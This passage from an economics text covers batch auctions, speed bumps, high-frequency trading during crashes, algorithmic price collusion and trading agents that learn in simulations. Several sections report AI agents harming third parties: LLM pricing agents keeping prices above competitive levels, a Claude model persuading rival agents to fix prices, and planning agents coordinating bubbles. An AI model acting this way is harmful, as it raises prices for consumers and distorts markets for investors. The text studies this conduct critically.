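Budish and his colleagues blame the exchanges' rules rather than the firms. An exchange that handles messages strictly in order of arrival always rewards the fastest firm, however small its lead. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for an interval such as a tenth of a second and then matches them at a single price.

Batch auctions reduce the value of speed in two ways. First, if one firm is 10 microseconds faster than another and each batch lasts 100 milliseconds, the lead matters only when news comes so late in the batch that the fast firm can still react and the slow one cannot. This happens for about one piece of news in 10,000. Second, snipers have to compete on price. If a stale offer of 100 shares stands at $10.01 and the shares are now worth $10.11, a sniper who bids $10.02 will lose to one who bids $10.05. Competing bids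 push the auction price to near $10.11, so the market maker loses very little even if it failed to cancel its offer.

Market makers who face less risk from snipers could offer more shares at better prices. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that this would also make very small crashes less likely. They added that continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast, whereas batch auctions allow for the time real machines need.

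Hardly any investor would notice a delay of a tenth of a second, but batches could cause more serious problems for market makers and exchanges. A market maker that sells a fund in New York and buys futures in Chicago as a hedge would have to wait until the end of the batch to learn whether the first trade had gone through. The futures price could move in the meantime, and the market maker might widen its spread to cover this risk. A single exchange that adopted batches could also lose business to rivals that kept trading continuously. Exchanges earn money by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, so ending the race for speed would reduce their revenue.

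There is little direct evidence on how batches would perform in a large modern market. The 17% saving comes from a formula that assumes competition would pass the gains on to investors. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. The switch shows that exchanges can see advantages in continuous trading, but it is weak evidence about Budish's design because Taiwan's batches were much longer than the ones he proposes.

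### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. If it delays every message equally, the market maker's cancellation and the snipers' orders arrive in the same sequence as before, and the same firm wins. To change the outcome, the delay has to favour one side. IEX, an American exchange, delays all incoming messages by 350 microseconds, but its own computers can adjust the prices of certain waiting orders in the meantime. Other exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that would trade immediately, which would give market makers time to cancel.

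TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a delay of this second type, of one to three milliseconds, in September 2015. Researchers disagree about its effect. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues (2017) found that fast market makers on Alpha did better, while trading costs rose across the Canadian market. An investor who wants many shares usually sends orders to several exchanges at once. Market makers on Alpha could see the trades on other exchanges and withdraw their offers before the delayed order arrived. This protected them from well-informed buyers, who then did more of their trading with market makers elsewhere. Lisa Anderson and colleagues at the Bank of Canada (2018), however, found no evidence that Alpha's redesign had affected trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

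Both results are compatible with a modest shift of costs from one exchange to others. Chen and Foley's finding also supports the main objection to one-sided delays, that they make displayed prices less reliable. In 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by Cboe, a large exchange operator, to delay incoming orders by four milliseconds on one of its exchanges. The SEC found that Cboe had not shown the delay would treat traders fairly.

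### When many shares move together

A narrow spread on a quiet day does not guarantee that anyone will buy during a sudden fall. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) examined what high-frequency traders do when prices move sharply. They selected the largest 0.1 per cent of ten-second price changes, about 45,000, from Nasdaq records for 40 large companies in 2008 and 2009. The average move was just under half a per cent, and two thirds came in the autumn of 2008, at the height of the financial crisis.

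On average, high-frequency traders bought when prices fell sharply and sold when they rose sharply. They did so even in the largest moves and when the price did not reverse, so they sometimes traded with people who knew more. Supplying liquidity was still profitable in an average move, and the firms seem to have earned more on days when such moves occurred. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the moves. The records cover only trades on Nasdaq, so some of these firms may have done the opposite on another exchange, though there is no particular reason to expect it.

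When several shares moved sharply at the same time, high-frequency traders instead took more liquidity than they supplied. A likely reason is that each firm limits how much it is willing to hold, which also kept fast traders from absorbing the selling in May 2010. Suppose a firm holds $1 million of each of 25 shares, and each holding typically gains or loses $10,000 over a short period. If the shares move independently, many gains and losses cancel out, and the typical change in the whole portfolio is √25 × $10,000, or $50,000. If they all fall together, the portfolio loses $250,000. A program with a fixed risk limit then has to stop buying and perhaps sell, whatever the companies are worth.

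An exchange can pay market makers to stay in the market. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, tested whether this works, using orders for 37 large French shares on the Paris exchange in 2013. Designated market makers there had a contract to keep offers to buy and sell in the order book in return for lower fees and small rebates. All of those in the sample were also high-frequency traders. The researchers looked for periods when a price fell steadily and faster than its normal volatility would explain.

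The pattern matched the American one. Designated market makers bought when a single share was falling, but joined the selling when several fell at once. Slower traders then bought, presumably because the shares had become cheap. The contract did little to prevent this. It required offers during 95% of the trading day, at any price, so a market maker could be absent for about 25 minutes a day without breaking it. The rebate was at most 0.22 basis points, while anyone who has just bought loses 100 basis points if the price falls 1%. On average, the falls also lasted, which suggests that the sellers were well informed and that buying from them would have lost money.

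So fast traders absorb shocks to a single share fairly well and shocks to many shares badly. The fall in price per unit sold, λ, therefore stays low in the first case and rises in the second, when forced selling also tends to be greatest. The evidence is less clear for very short crashes. Desagre, Laly and colleagues studied 1.5-second crashes in 74 Nasdaq shares of all sizes and called high-frequency traders' behaviour "ambiguous" (*High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, 2019).

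Nanyang Technological University's *Quantitative Trading* (2026) summarises a study by Lin William Cong, Qu Yuanyu and Wu Weixing that found a different asymmetry in mainland Chinese shares from 2015 to 2023. Shares with more quantitative trading, in which algorithms choose or carry out the trades, were less likely to suffer extreme losses when the whole market fell. But an extreme loss in one of these shares was more likely to spread to the market, which the researchers attribute to firms using similar signals and risk rules.

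The finding that quantitative trading protects shares in a falling market need not contradict the results from Nasdaq and Paris, because the studies measure different things. Brogaard and Bellia recorded who bought and sold over seconds or minutes, while the Chinese study compares shares with more and less quantitative trading. A share could do better than others in a falling market even if its fast traders were selling at the worst moments. Quantitative firms may also prefer shares that were already more resilient. The Chinese study does agree with the other two about severe conditions, since the protective effect weakened and the spread of losses increased when prices were falling rapidly. When liquidity was merely scarce, quantitative traders tended to supply it.

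## Pricing algorithms that settle above competitive prices

Sellers who face the same rivals every day may learn not to undercut them. If every price cut prompts a rival to cut too, a seller can earn more by leaving its price alone. Prices can then stay supracompetitive, meaning above the level that independent competition would produce. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers never agreed to it. Pricing programs may be better at sustaining it than people, who find it hard without talking to one another, especially when there are more than two or three sellers.

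### The learning rule

Most simulations of this kind use Q-learning, in which the agent corrects one entry in its table of payoff estimates after each action:

Q(*s*,*a*) ← (1 − α)Q(*s*,*a*) + α[*r* + δ max Q(*s*′,·)]

- *s* is the state, or what the agent observes before it acts, such as the prices that both sellers charged in the last round.
- *a* is the action, here the price it sets.
- *r* is the reward, here its profit in that round.
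- *s*′ is the state that follows, and max Q(*s*′,·) is the highest estimate in the table for any action in that state.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to future profit.
- α, also between 0 and 1, is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose a seller estimates the value of charging some price at 100, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The seller charges that price, earns 8 and arrives in a state where its highest estimate is 120. This outcome implies a value of 8 + 0.95 × 120 = 122, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 122 = 103.3.

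The term with δ allows an agent to learn to avoid price cuts. A price cut may raise *r*, the profit in the current round. But if the rival responds with a low price, the cut leads to a state in which no price earns much, and the agent's estimate of the value of cutting falls. An agent with δ = 0 ignores the next state, so it cannot learn from this effect.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two such agents repeatedly set prices at the same time. The agents started with no knowledge of demand and could not communicate. Each remembered only the two prices from the previous round and chose among 15 prices, ranging from below the competitive level to above the monopoly level, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. The agents picked prices at random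 at first, then did so less and less often.

The two products are similar but not identical. If seller *i* offers quality *a*ᵢ at price *p*ᵢ, its share of potential customers is

*q*ᵢ = exp((*a*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)/μ) / [exp((*a*₁ − *p*₁)/μ) + exp((*a*₂ − *p*₂)/μ) + exp(*a*₀/μ)].

The term with *a*₀ represents customers who buy from neither seller, and a smaller μ makes customers more willing to switch sellers for a small saving. A seller with unit cost *c*ᵢ earns a profit of (*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)*q*ᵢ per potential customer. If both sellers have a quality of 2 and a unit cost of $1, with μ = 0.25 and *a*₀ = 0, the profits are as follows.

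| Prices | Profit per potential customer |
|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 (competitive) | 22 cents each |
| Both charge $1.92 (monopoly) | 34 cents each |
| One cuts to $1.66, the other stays at $1.92 | 41 cents and 20 cents |

A seller that undercuts a rival at the monopoly price gains about 7 cents immediately. It loses about 11 cents if even one round at competitive prices follows, so a brief response from the rival is enough to make the cut unprofitable.

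Calvano and his colleagues measured the outcome with an index called the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is a seller's average profit once learning has ended, πᴺ is its profit in the competitive equilibrium of a single round, and πᴹ is its profit when the two sellers price like a monopolist. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, it averaged between 70% and 90%. In the combination they studied most closely it was 85%, which corresponds to about 32 cents in the table.

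The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It fell only to 76% when one of two sellers had half the other's costs. The largest drop came when one seller entered and left the market at random, but the gain stayed far above zero.

### A forced price cut

High prices alone do not prove tacit collusion, because agents that have learned badly may also charge too much. So once the agents' strategies had settled, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, to the most profitable level for that round. Both agents then went back to their strategies.

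In the next round the rival cut its price too. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54, still above the competitive 1.47, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and on average it cost the agent that made it 3–4% of its discounted profits.

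Economists call the rival's response punishment and the gradual return forgiveness, though the agents are only following a table of numbers. Forgiveness probably had to emerge, because the agents often cut prices by accident while experimenting, and a pair that answered every cut with permanently low prices would have got stuck there. When the forced cut was small, both agents priced below it in the next round, which is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to their resting point.

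### Strategy or failed learning

Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning agents restrict output and so raise prices. The effect was even larger for agents that had no memory and gave no weight to the future. Such agents cannot punish rivals, so their high prices looked like a failure to learn.

Calvano and colleagues ran the same check and got the opposite result. Without memory, their agents came close to competitive prices. With δ lowered to 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, and the spacing of the 15 prices could explain about 12 percentage points of that. In half of the main sessions, each agent's strategy was the best reply to the other's, and on average, imperfect replies reduced the agents' payoffs by only 0.2%.

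This answers the objection for their own market, but other designs behave differently. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that agents settled on high prices when they learned only from the price they had just charged, and on nearly competitive prices when they also worked out what the other prices would have earned. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who simulated battery operators trading electricity, argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive behaviour can come from too little exploration.

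The evidence from the forced price cut is also somewhat ambiguous. Calvano and his colleagues mapped one pair of strategies completely and found that, from every starting point except the usual pair of prices, the market first moved towards low prices and then returned to the usual ones. This happened even when a seller had raised its price, which a cartel has no reason to punish. The agents may have learned to respond to anything unusual by starting again from low prices, which deters undercutting but is not a specific response to it.

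Buyers pay the same whether a seller's pricing program has failed to learn or has correctly learned that price cuts are unprofitable, but the cause affects how long high prices last. In the first case the seller is losing money and so has a reason to replace the program, but in the second it has no such reason.

### Language models as price setters

Learning this way is slow. At mid-range settings, Calvano's agents needed 850,000 rounds on average, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, however. A firm could also train its agent in a simulator first, but training with one partner transfers poorly to another. When the researchers paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The agents then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

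LLM agents do not need to practise in each new market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this as the starting point for *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, set prices for two competing sellers. Before each decision, the model read recent prices and profits, along with notes it had written in earlier rounds. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price, although no one had told them to collude and they could not contact each other.

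Small changes to the agents' instructions made a large difference to prices. In both main versions, the researchers told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In the first they added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability, and in the second that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions and higher with the first. The agents wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars, and the researchers found evidence that this concern helped keep prices up. A shop owner could easily write the first version without thinking of collusion, and a regulator who read it would find nothing to object to.

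These experiments largely answer the objection about training time. They do less to answer the objection that two copies of the same program may coordinate more easily than two different programs, which Calvano and his colleagues raised themselves. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which examines markets with different language models, notes that almost all earlier research gave every firm the same algorithm and most of it included only two firms.

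Agents can also limit competition in ways that are not visible from comparing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), LLM agents chose how much of several goods to sell, and they divided the market between them. If two firms each sell mainly a different good, each faces little competition, and their prices need not match.

LLM agents that can talk to each other may agree on prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on business tasks, runs a simulation in which agents operate competing vending machines and can email each other. In February 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its rivals to charge agreed prices. The instructions told each agent to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so this is weak evidence about agents with more careful instructions. The agreement was also an ordinary cartel with a written record, which competition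 authorities already know how to prosecute.

### German petrol stations

Real rivals have different costs, locations and managers, and often different software. The best field evidence on them comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. Since 2013, these stations have had to report every price change in real time, so a program can track rivals' prices constantly. AI software for setting petrol prices became widely available there in 2017.

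No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. Two of them describe the method in an article with the same main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). For each station, they looked for the sharpest break in each of four measures: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, and the response of prices to crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

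Stations that adopted the software might have had higher margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) anyway, perhaps because they had better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that supports the software makes adoption cheaper for all its stations, regardless of conditions at any one of them. By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

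Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted pricing algorithms, but did not rise if only some did. Better demand forecasting is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it should also help a station that is the only one to adopt.

An earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports that in places with two stations, average prices rose by 4 cents a litre when both adopted pricing algorithms. This adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted them. By then, stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Both findings fit a program that slowly learns that undercutting is unprofitable.

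The main weakness is that adoption is inferred. The draft used three signs of adoption instead of four and counted about 30% of stations as adopters, yet its estimate for places where both stations adopted was 38%, almost the same as in the final version. Random mistakes in classifying stations would normally hide an effect rather than create one. But both versions identify adopters by how they set prices, so something else that changed a station's pricing and margins at the same time could be mistaken for adoption.

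Programs can also raise prices without learning to punish rivals. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, showed that simple algorithms that react to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. If a fast program always undercuts a slower rival, the rival gains little by lowering its price, so it may keep its price high. This is an unlikely explanation for the German results, because the same effect should also appear when only one station has the software.

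Rival stations may have bought the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used the products of one vendor, a2i Systems. The data do not show which program each station had, so the high margins may have come from separate programs that learned not to undercut each other or from one program that set prices for competing stations.

### Pooled data and a common vendor

Pricing software can weaken competition in several ways, and the law treats them differently.

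| Route | What rivals share | Why prices may rise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned restraint | Nothing beyond visible prices | Each program has learned that rivals answer a price cut |
| Pooled data | Confidential prices and sales | Each seller knows what rivals really charge and has less fear of asking too much |
| One vendor pricing for rivals | The program | The program can take the rivals' profits into account |

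The dispute over RealPage, a Texas company, involves the last two. Its software recommends rents to American landlords each day, which they are free to ignore. Renters and the Department of Justice alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential rent data, which it used in its recommendations to all of them. RealPage's lawyer replied, in The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025), that advertised rents are typically higher than actual ones, so using actual rents had led to lower rents and fewer empty flats.

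Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords with pricing software adjusted rents faster to demand, including by lowering them in weak markets. But *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) reports that their latest results show a common algorithm takes competitors' profits into account. Tenants pay for the resulting increase in profits and the algorithm doesn't count their losses, whereas all the drivers in Braess's network would benefit from taking one another's delays into account.

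Prices may settle above competitive levels even when rivals don't share a vendor. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) points out that separate programs built on similar data or the same pre-trained model can make correlated predictions, which leaves each firm less uncertain about what its competitors will charge.

### The need for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A seller that keeps its price high because it expects rivals to do the same has not broken this law. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not violate competition law, even if the result is tacit collusion. When two Q-learning algorithms keep prices high, neither they nor their owners have communicated, so a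 prosecutor has no agreement to find.

It is easier to argue that landlords had an agreement when they all have contracts with the same vendor, but those contracts may not be enough to prove one. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. On appeal, the guests who sued no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another. The court held that separate licences for the same product did not by themselves restrain competition. The plaintiffs suing RealPage go further by alleging that landlords shared confidential data through the software.

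No court has yet decided whether those allegations are true. The cases stand as follows:

- The Department of Justice and RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. It accepted a monitor for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025).
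- Ten states had joined the federal lawsuit but were not part of that settlement.
- In the renters' class action, 41 landlords and property managers agreed to pay $359.9 million, also without admitting liability. The court gave final approval on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The formula for dividing the money assumes overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, but no trial has tested these figures.
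- The renters' claims against RealPage and the landlords that did not settle continue.

The federal settlement mostly restricts RealPage's use of data. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and any confidential data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned competing users' prices, but rivals can still buy the same program. California and New York enacted laws against some uses of rent-setting software in October 2025, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have passed their own restrictions.

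Limits on pricing data do not always lower prices. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) examines a petrol market where a legal settlement left one firm without detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices while the others kept theirs. Competition weakened and margins rose. A firm that cannot see its rivals' price changes cannot respond to each one, so its rivals can expect its price to stay the same. The RealPage settlement applies to every user of the software, which makes this problem less likely.

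None of these terms would stop programs that learn from public prices alone not to undercut rivals. Some economists therefore want the law to cover the pricing rule itself. Authorities could put a company's program in a simulated market, force a price cut and observe the response, an experiment they cannot run on a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest flagging programs that respond to rivals' cuts in a way that keeps prices high. But competitive sellers also lower their prices when a rival does, so a quick match alone proves little. The test would also have to include the rival's actual program, since Calvano's agents largely stopped colluding, at least for a while, when they were paired with a new rival.

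## Self-taught trading agents in simulated markets

Researchers could infer which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software, but in financial markets it is hard to tell which trader uses which algorithm. There are no public data on this, and a cautious order looks the same whether a person, a fixed rule or a learning agent chose it. In a simulated market, economists know every agent's program, can run the same market a thousand times, and can force a single trade to see how the other agents respond.

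### Two traders with the same information

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extended a model of trading that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In every round, people trade a contract that expires at the end of the round and then pays out. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Informed traders know what the contract will pay. In the main version there are two of them, and Q-learning agents play both.
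- Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the contract's value, such as a need for cash.
- Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the contract's usual value and sell when it is above, without asking why it moved. They could be pension funds hedging a risk, or private investors who trade on price charts.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and noise orders, but not who sent them. It sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and stays close to its best estimate of the contract's value.

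Each informed trader's purchases raise the price for both. In the main version, the price rises by about 1/500 of a dollar for each unit either of them buys. Suppose the contract usually pays $1 but will pay $2 this time, and the noise traders' orders cancel out. If the two informed traders buy *x*₁ and *x*₂ units, the price is 1 + (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/500, and the first trader earns *x*₁ × [1 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/500].

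| Orders | Price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 167 (competition) | $1.67 | $55.56 | $55.56 |
| Both buy 125 (cartel) | $1.50 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| First buys 188, second buys 125 | $1.63 | $70.31 | $46.88 |

The traders face the same temptation as two shops that could undercut each other, but for the traders, restraint means trading less on what they know. Even the competitive traders are somewhat cautious, since neither buys enough to push the price up to $2. The cartel's orders are a quarter smaller than those of the competitive traders.

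Dou and his colleagues measured profits with Δ, an index that Calvano and colleagues had used for pricing agents. It is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In a market with little noise, the agents reached an average of about 0.75. Their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel would earn 12.5% more in this market. Δ shows how closely the agents approached cartel behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how much money was at stake.

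### How the agents learn to punish

An agent cannot see its rival's orders. It knows the contract's current value, and it remembers the previous round's price and value. With 31 possible prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 entries. Dou and colleagues explain in broad terms how restraint emerges from it:

1. At first both agents pick orders at random. Against a random rival, large orders earn more on average, so both agents come to favour them in every state.
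2. As the experimenting fades, both keep placing large orders. The price moves a long way in each round, profits are low, and the agents' estimates for rounds that follow a large price move fall.
3. Occasionally the price has moved only a little. A large order then leads back to the unprofitable state, so its estimate falls as well, until a smaller order looks better.
4. Once both agents place small orders after a small price move, both earn more. Their estimates for small orders rise, and they keep placing them. After a large price move, large orders still have the highest estimate.

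The agents learn a price-trigger strategy, which Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984 for cartels whose members cannot observe one another's sales. Both agents limit their trading as long as the price stays near the level that mutual restraint would produce. When the price crosses a threshold, both trade heavily for a while and earn less.

To test this, the researchers waited until learning had finished and then added an unexpected noise order. The agents did not respond on average to an order about 0.25% the size of their own average order. After orders of 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both agents traded more heavily in the next round, by a similar amount in each case, and slightly more heavily than usual in the round after that. An outsider's order can therefore set off the punishment, because the agents see only the price. In another test, the researchers forced one agent to place a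 larger order for a single round. That agent made more money in that round, but in the next round both agents traded heavily and earned less.

In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' memory, and Δ fell to zero. An agent without that price cannot respond to its rival but can still learn badly, so poor learning in general cannot explain the high profits here.

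This kind of restraint requires prices that reveal a lot about what the informed traders did, which happens only when noise is low and there are many information-insensitive investors. If there are few such investors, the market maker mostly tries to match the price to the contract's value, and informed traders can profit only by hiding among the noise traders. The price then reveals too little for either agent to monitor the other, however small the noise. Petrol stations do not have this problem, because rivals can see each other's prices directly.

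### How bad luck produces restraint

In a noisy market, the agents did not learn to punish each other. When the researchers forced one agent to place a large order, the other behaved as before. Both still earned more than competitive traders would.

Q-learning's uneven response to good and bad luck explains this result. In the noisy version, a typical noise order moves the price by about 20 cents, which adds or subtracts about $33 of profit on an order of 167 units but only $25 on an order of 125. Suppose an agent places a large order and loses money several times because noise traders happened to be buying too. Its estimate for that order falls, so it stops placing it and gets no new results to correct the estimate. After a lucky run, the agent keeps placing the order, and later results bring the estimate back down to the true average. Profits on larger orders vary more, so the agents permanently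 drop more of them.

Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence". The two respond differently to changes in the agents' settings. In the quiet market, profits rose when the agents gave more weight to the future, which is consistent with the prospect of later losses deterring large orders. In the noisy market, this weight had almost no effect. A higher learning rate raised profits there because it gives a few recent results more weight, so bad luck distorts the agents' estimates more. With a very low rate, most of the extra profit disappeared.

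Profits were highest relative to the competitive level when noise was either very low or very high. Goldstein later summarised this work as finding no collusion at middling levels of noise, but the March 2025 version of the paper reports that profits there were lower yet still above the competitive level, as they were throughout the range. This difference matters little for the mechanisms, but it affects how widely we should expect to find them.

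Restraint that comes from bad luck seems fragile, because the owner of a better learner can profit from it. In the noisy market, an agent with a low learning rate did well against a rival with a high one. Dou and colleagues doubt that anyone would upgrade, because rivals would follow and all of them would earn less. When the researchers let agents choose their own learning rates, the agents settled on high ones. But in practice firms choose the software, and trading firms bought faster data links despite facing much the same incentives.

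### What the other traders lose

When informed traders place smaller orders, the price reflects less of what they know. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of the informed traders' total order divided by the variance of the noise traders' order. In the example above, a perfect cartel's orders are three quarters the size of competitive ones, so informativeness is (3/4)², or 56%, of its competitive level.

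The simulated agents colluded imperfectly. If they held back by the same proportion in every round, a Δ of 0.75 would correspond to orders of about 146 units each. The price of a contract worth $2 would then be $1.58 instead of $1.67. Informativeness would be about 23% lower than under competition, and the pricing error would be 25% larger. These rough calculations from the model's formulas show that the damage to prices can be considerably larger than the 10% gain in profit suggests.

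The reported loss of liquidity is harder to interpret. Dou and colleagues define liquidity by how little the market maker's own holdings have to change when the noise traders' order changes, and by this measure it falls when the agents trade less aggressively. But price impact, the more usual measure, hardly changes in their main market because the demand of the information-insensitive investors fixes it at about 1/500 of a dollar per unit, so an investor who wanted to sell would notice very little difference.

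Who loses money to the agents depends on how noisy the market is. In the quiet market, each agent earned about 54 per round on average, almost all of it from the information-insensitive investors, who lost about 108. In the noisy market, the agents earned about the same, but 20 of their combined earnings came from noise traders and 88 from the information-insensitive investors. With even more noise, noise traders lost about 125 and the information-insensitive investors made a small profit. These figures are total losses, most of which would also occur under competition.

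### Is it collusion?

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the paper's use of the word "collusion". He argued that to collude is to have a secret agreement, usually for a wrongful purpose, yet the paper's abstract says there was no agreement, communication or intent. He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by how the agents behave. The agents must jointly earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short run by deviating from the shared strategy at the others' expense. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that they were looking for "implicit collusion that occurs between machines".

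Brown is right about the ordinary meaning and, for the most part, about current law, since American cartel law requires an agreement. But the phenomenon goes beyond normal market behaviour. All informed traders hold back a little to avoid moving the price against themselves, and the competitive benchmark already includes this restraint, so Δ measures only the restraint beyond it.

The word "collusion" fits the quiet market better than the noisy one. In the quiet market, each agent holds back because heavy trading triggers a costly response, which is close to what economists call tacit collusion. In the noisy market, each agent has misjudged large orders. It would earn more by placing them, and its rival would not respond. The agents' joint profits still meet the definition of collusion, but "shared error" would better describe the cause.

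### Market makers that learn

In these experiments the market maker sets prices competitively and the informed traders learn. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo reversed the roles in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*. Their Q-learning agents are market makers, and some customers know more about the asset than the agents do.

A market maker in this position has to allow for informed customers, who buy only when the asset is worth more than the price. Suppose an asset is worth $90 or $110 with equal probability. Half of the customers know which, and the other half buy or sell at random. If the asset is worth $110, all the informed customers and half of the rest buy, which is three quarters of the total. If it is worth $90, only a quarter buy. When a customer buys, the asset is therefore worth ¾ × $110 + ¼ × $90 = $105 on average. A competitive market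 maker would ask $105, because it would lose money at $100.

Colliard and his colleagues found that the agents learned to allow for informed customers and to adjust their prices after each trade, much as theory predicts. The agents also charged more than the competitive price. This extra margin shrank as the number of market makers grew, and tended to be smaller when customers had a greater information advantage. The agents' quotes therefore became less competitive over time, as trades revealed the asset's value and reduced the risk from informed customers. In theory, spreads should narrow as this risk falls, so the investors who should get the best prices lose part of the benefit.

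### Agents that plan ahead

The agents described so far respond to the last price they saw. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, presents later work with Goldstein and Ji in which the agents also have a planning module that anticipates how a trade now will affect the situation later. The market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited means.

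The planning agents learned to buy together to create a bubble, then to sell together while the feedback investors were still buying. They could also push the price too low and buy at the bottom. According to Goldstein, the planning agents, unlike simple Q-learning agents, amplified a genuine rise in the asset's value before letting the price settle back.

A made-up example shows why this is hard to coordinate. Two agents each buy 100 shares of a company at an average of $101, which moves the price from $100 to $102. Trend followers respond by buying, which pushes the price to $106. If the agents then sell their 200 shares together, they get an average of $105, the price falls to $104, and each makes $400. But if one sells just before the other, it gets an average of $105.50 and makes $450, while the other makes $350. Each therefore has a reason to sell first, and if both keep selling earlier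 to get ahead of the other, the bubble never forms.

Dou calls this problem time inconsistency, because a plan that both agents preferred at the start stops being in their interest once the bubble is large. Punishment is also weak, because if an agent deserts before the price has risen much, the other has no large bubble through which to punish it. The agents overcame both obstacles without communicating, using rules that build on the price-trigger strategy. When feedback trading was strong, their behaviour made prices much more volatile.

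The argument is weakest in its assumptions about trend followers. The agents need them to keep buying near the top, but real investors who repeatedly lost money this way might stop or run out of money. Still, real markets have contained large groups of trend followers. In 1987, portfolio insurers had to sell after every fall, and other traders sold ahead of them. An agent could find selling ahead of them profitable without any notion of manipulation.

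### Leaving a sound fund

Faulty learning can lower agents' profits as well as raise them. In the European Central Bank's mutual-fund experiment, Q-learning agents pulled their money out of sound funds and so made less than they could have. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, gives the full details.

The fund has 50 investors with $1 each. Thirty of them can redeem their share early for $1, and the other 20 always stay. The fund must sell $1.25 of assets to pay out each dollar, because it sells in a hurry. What remains earns a return that depends on the fund's strength, θ, a number between 0 and 1. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

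2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*).

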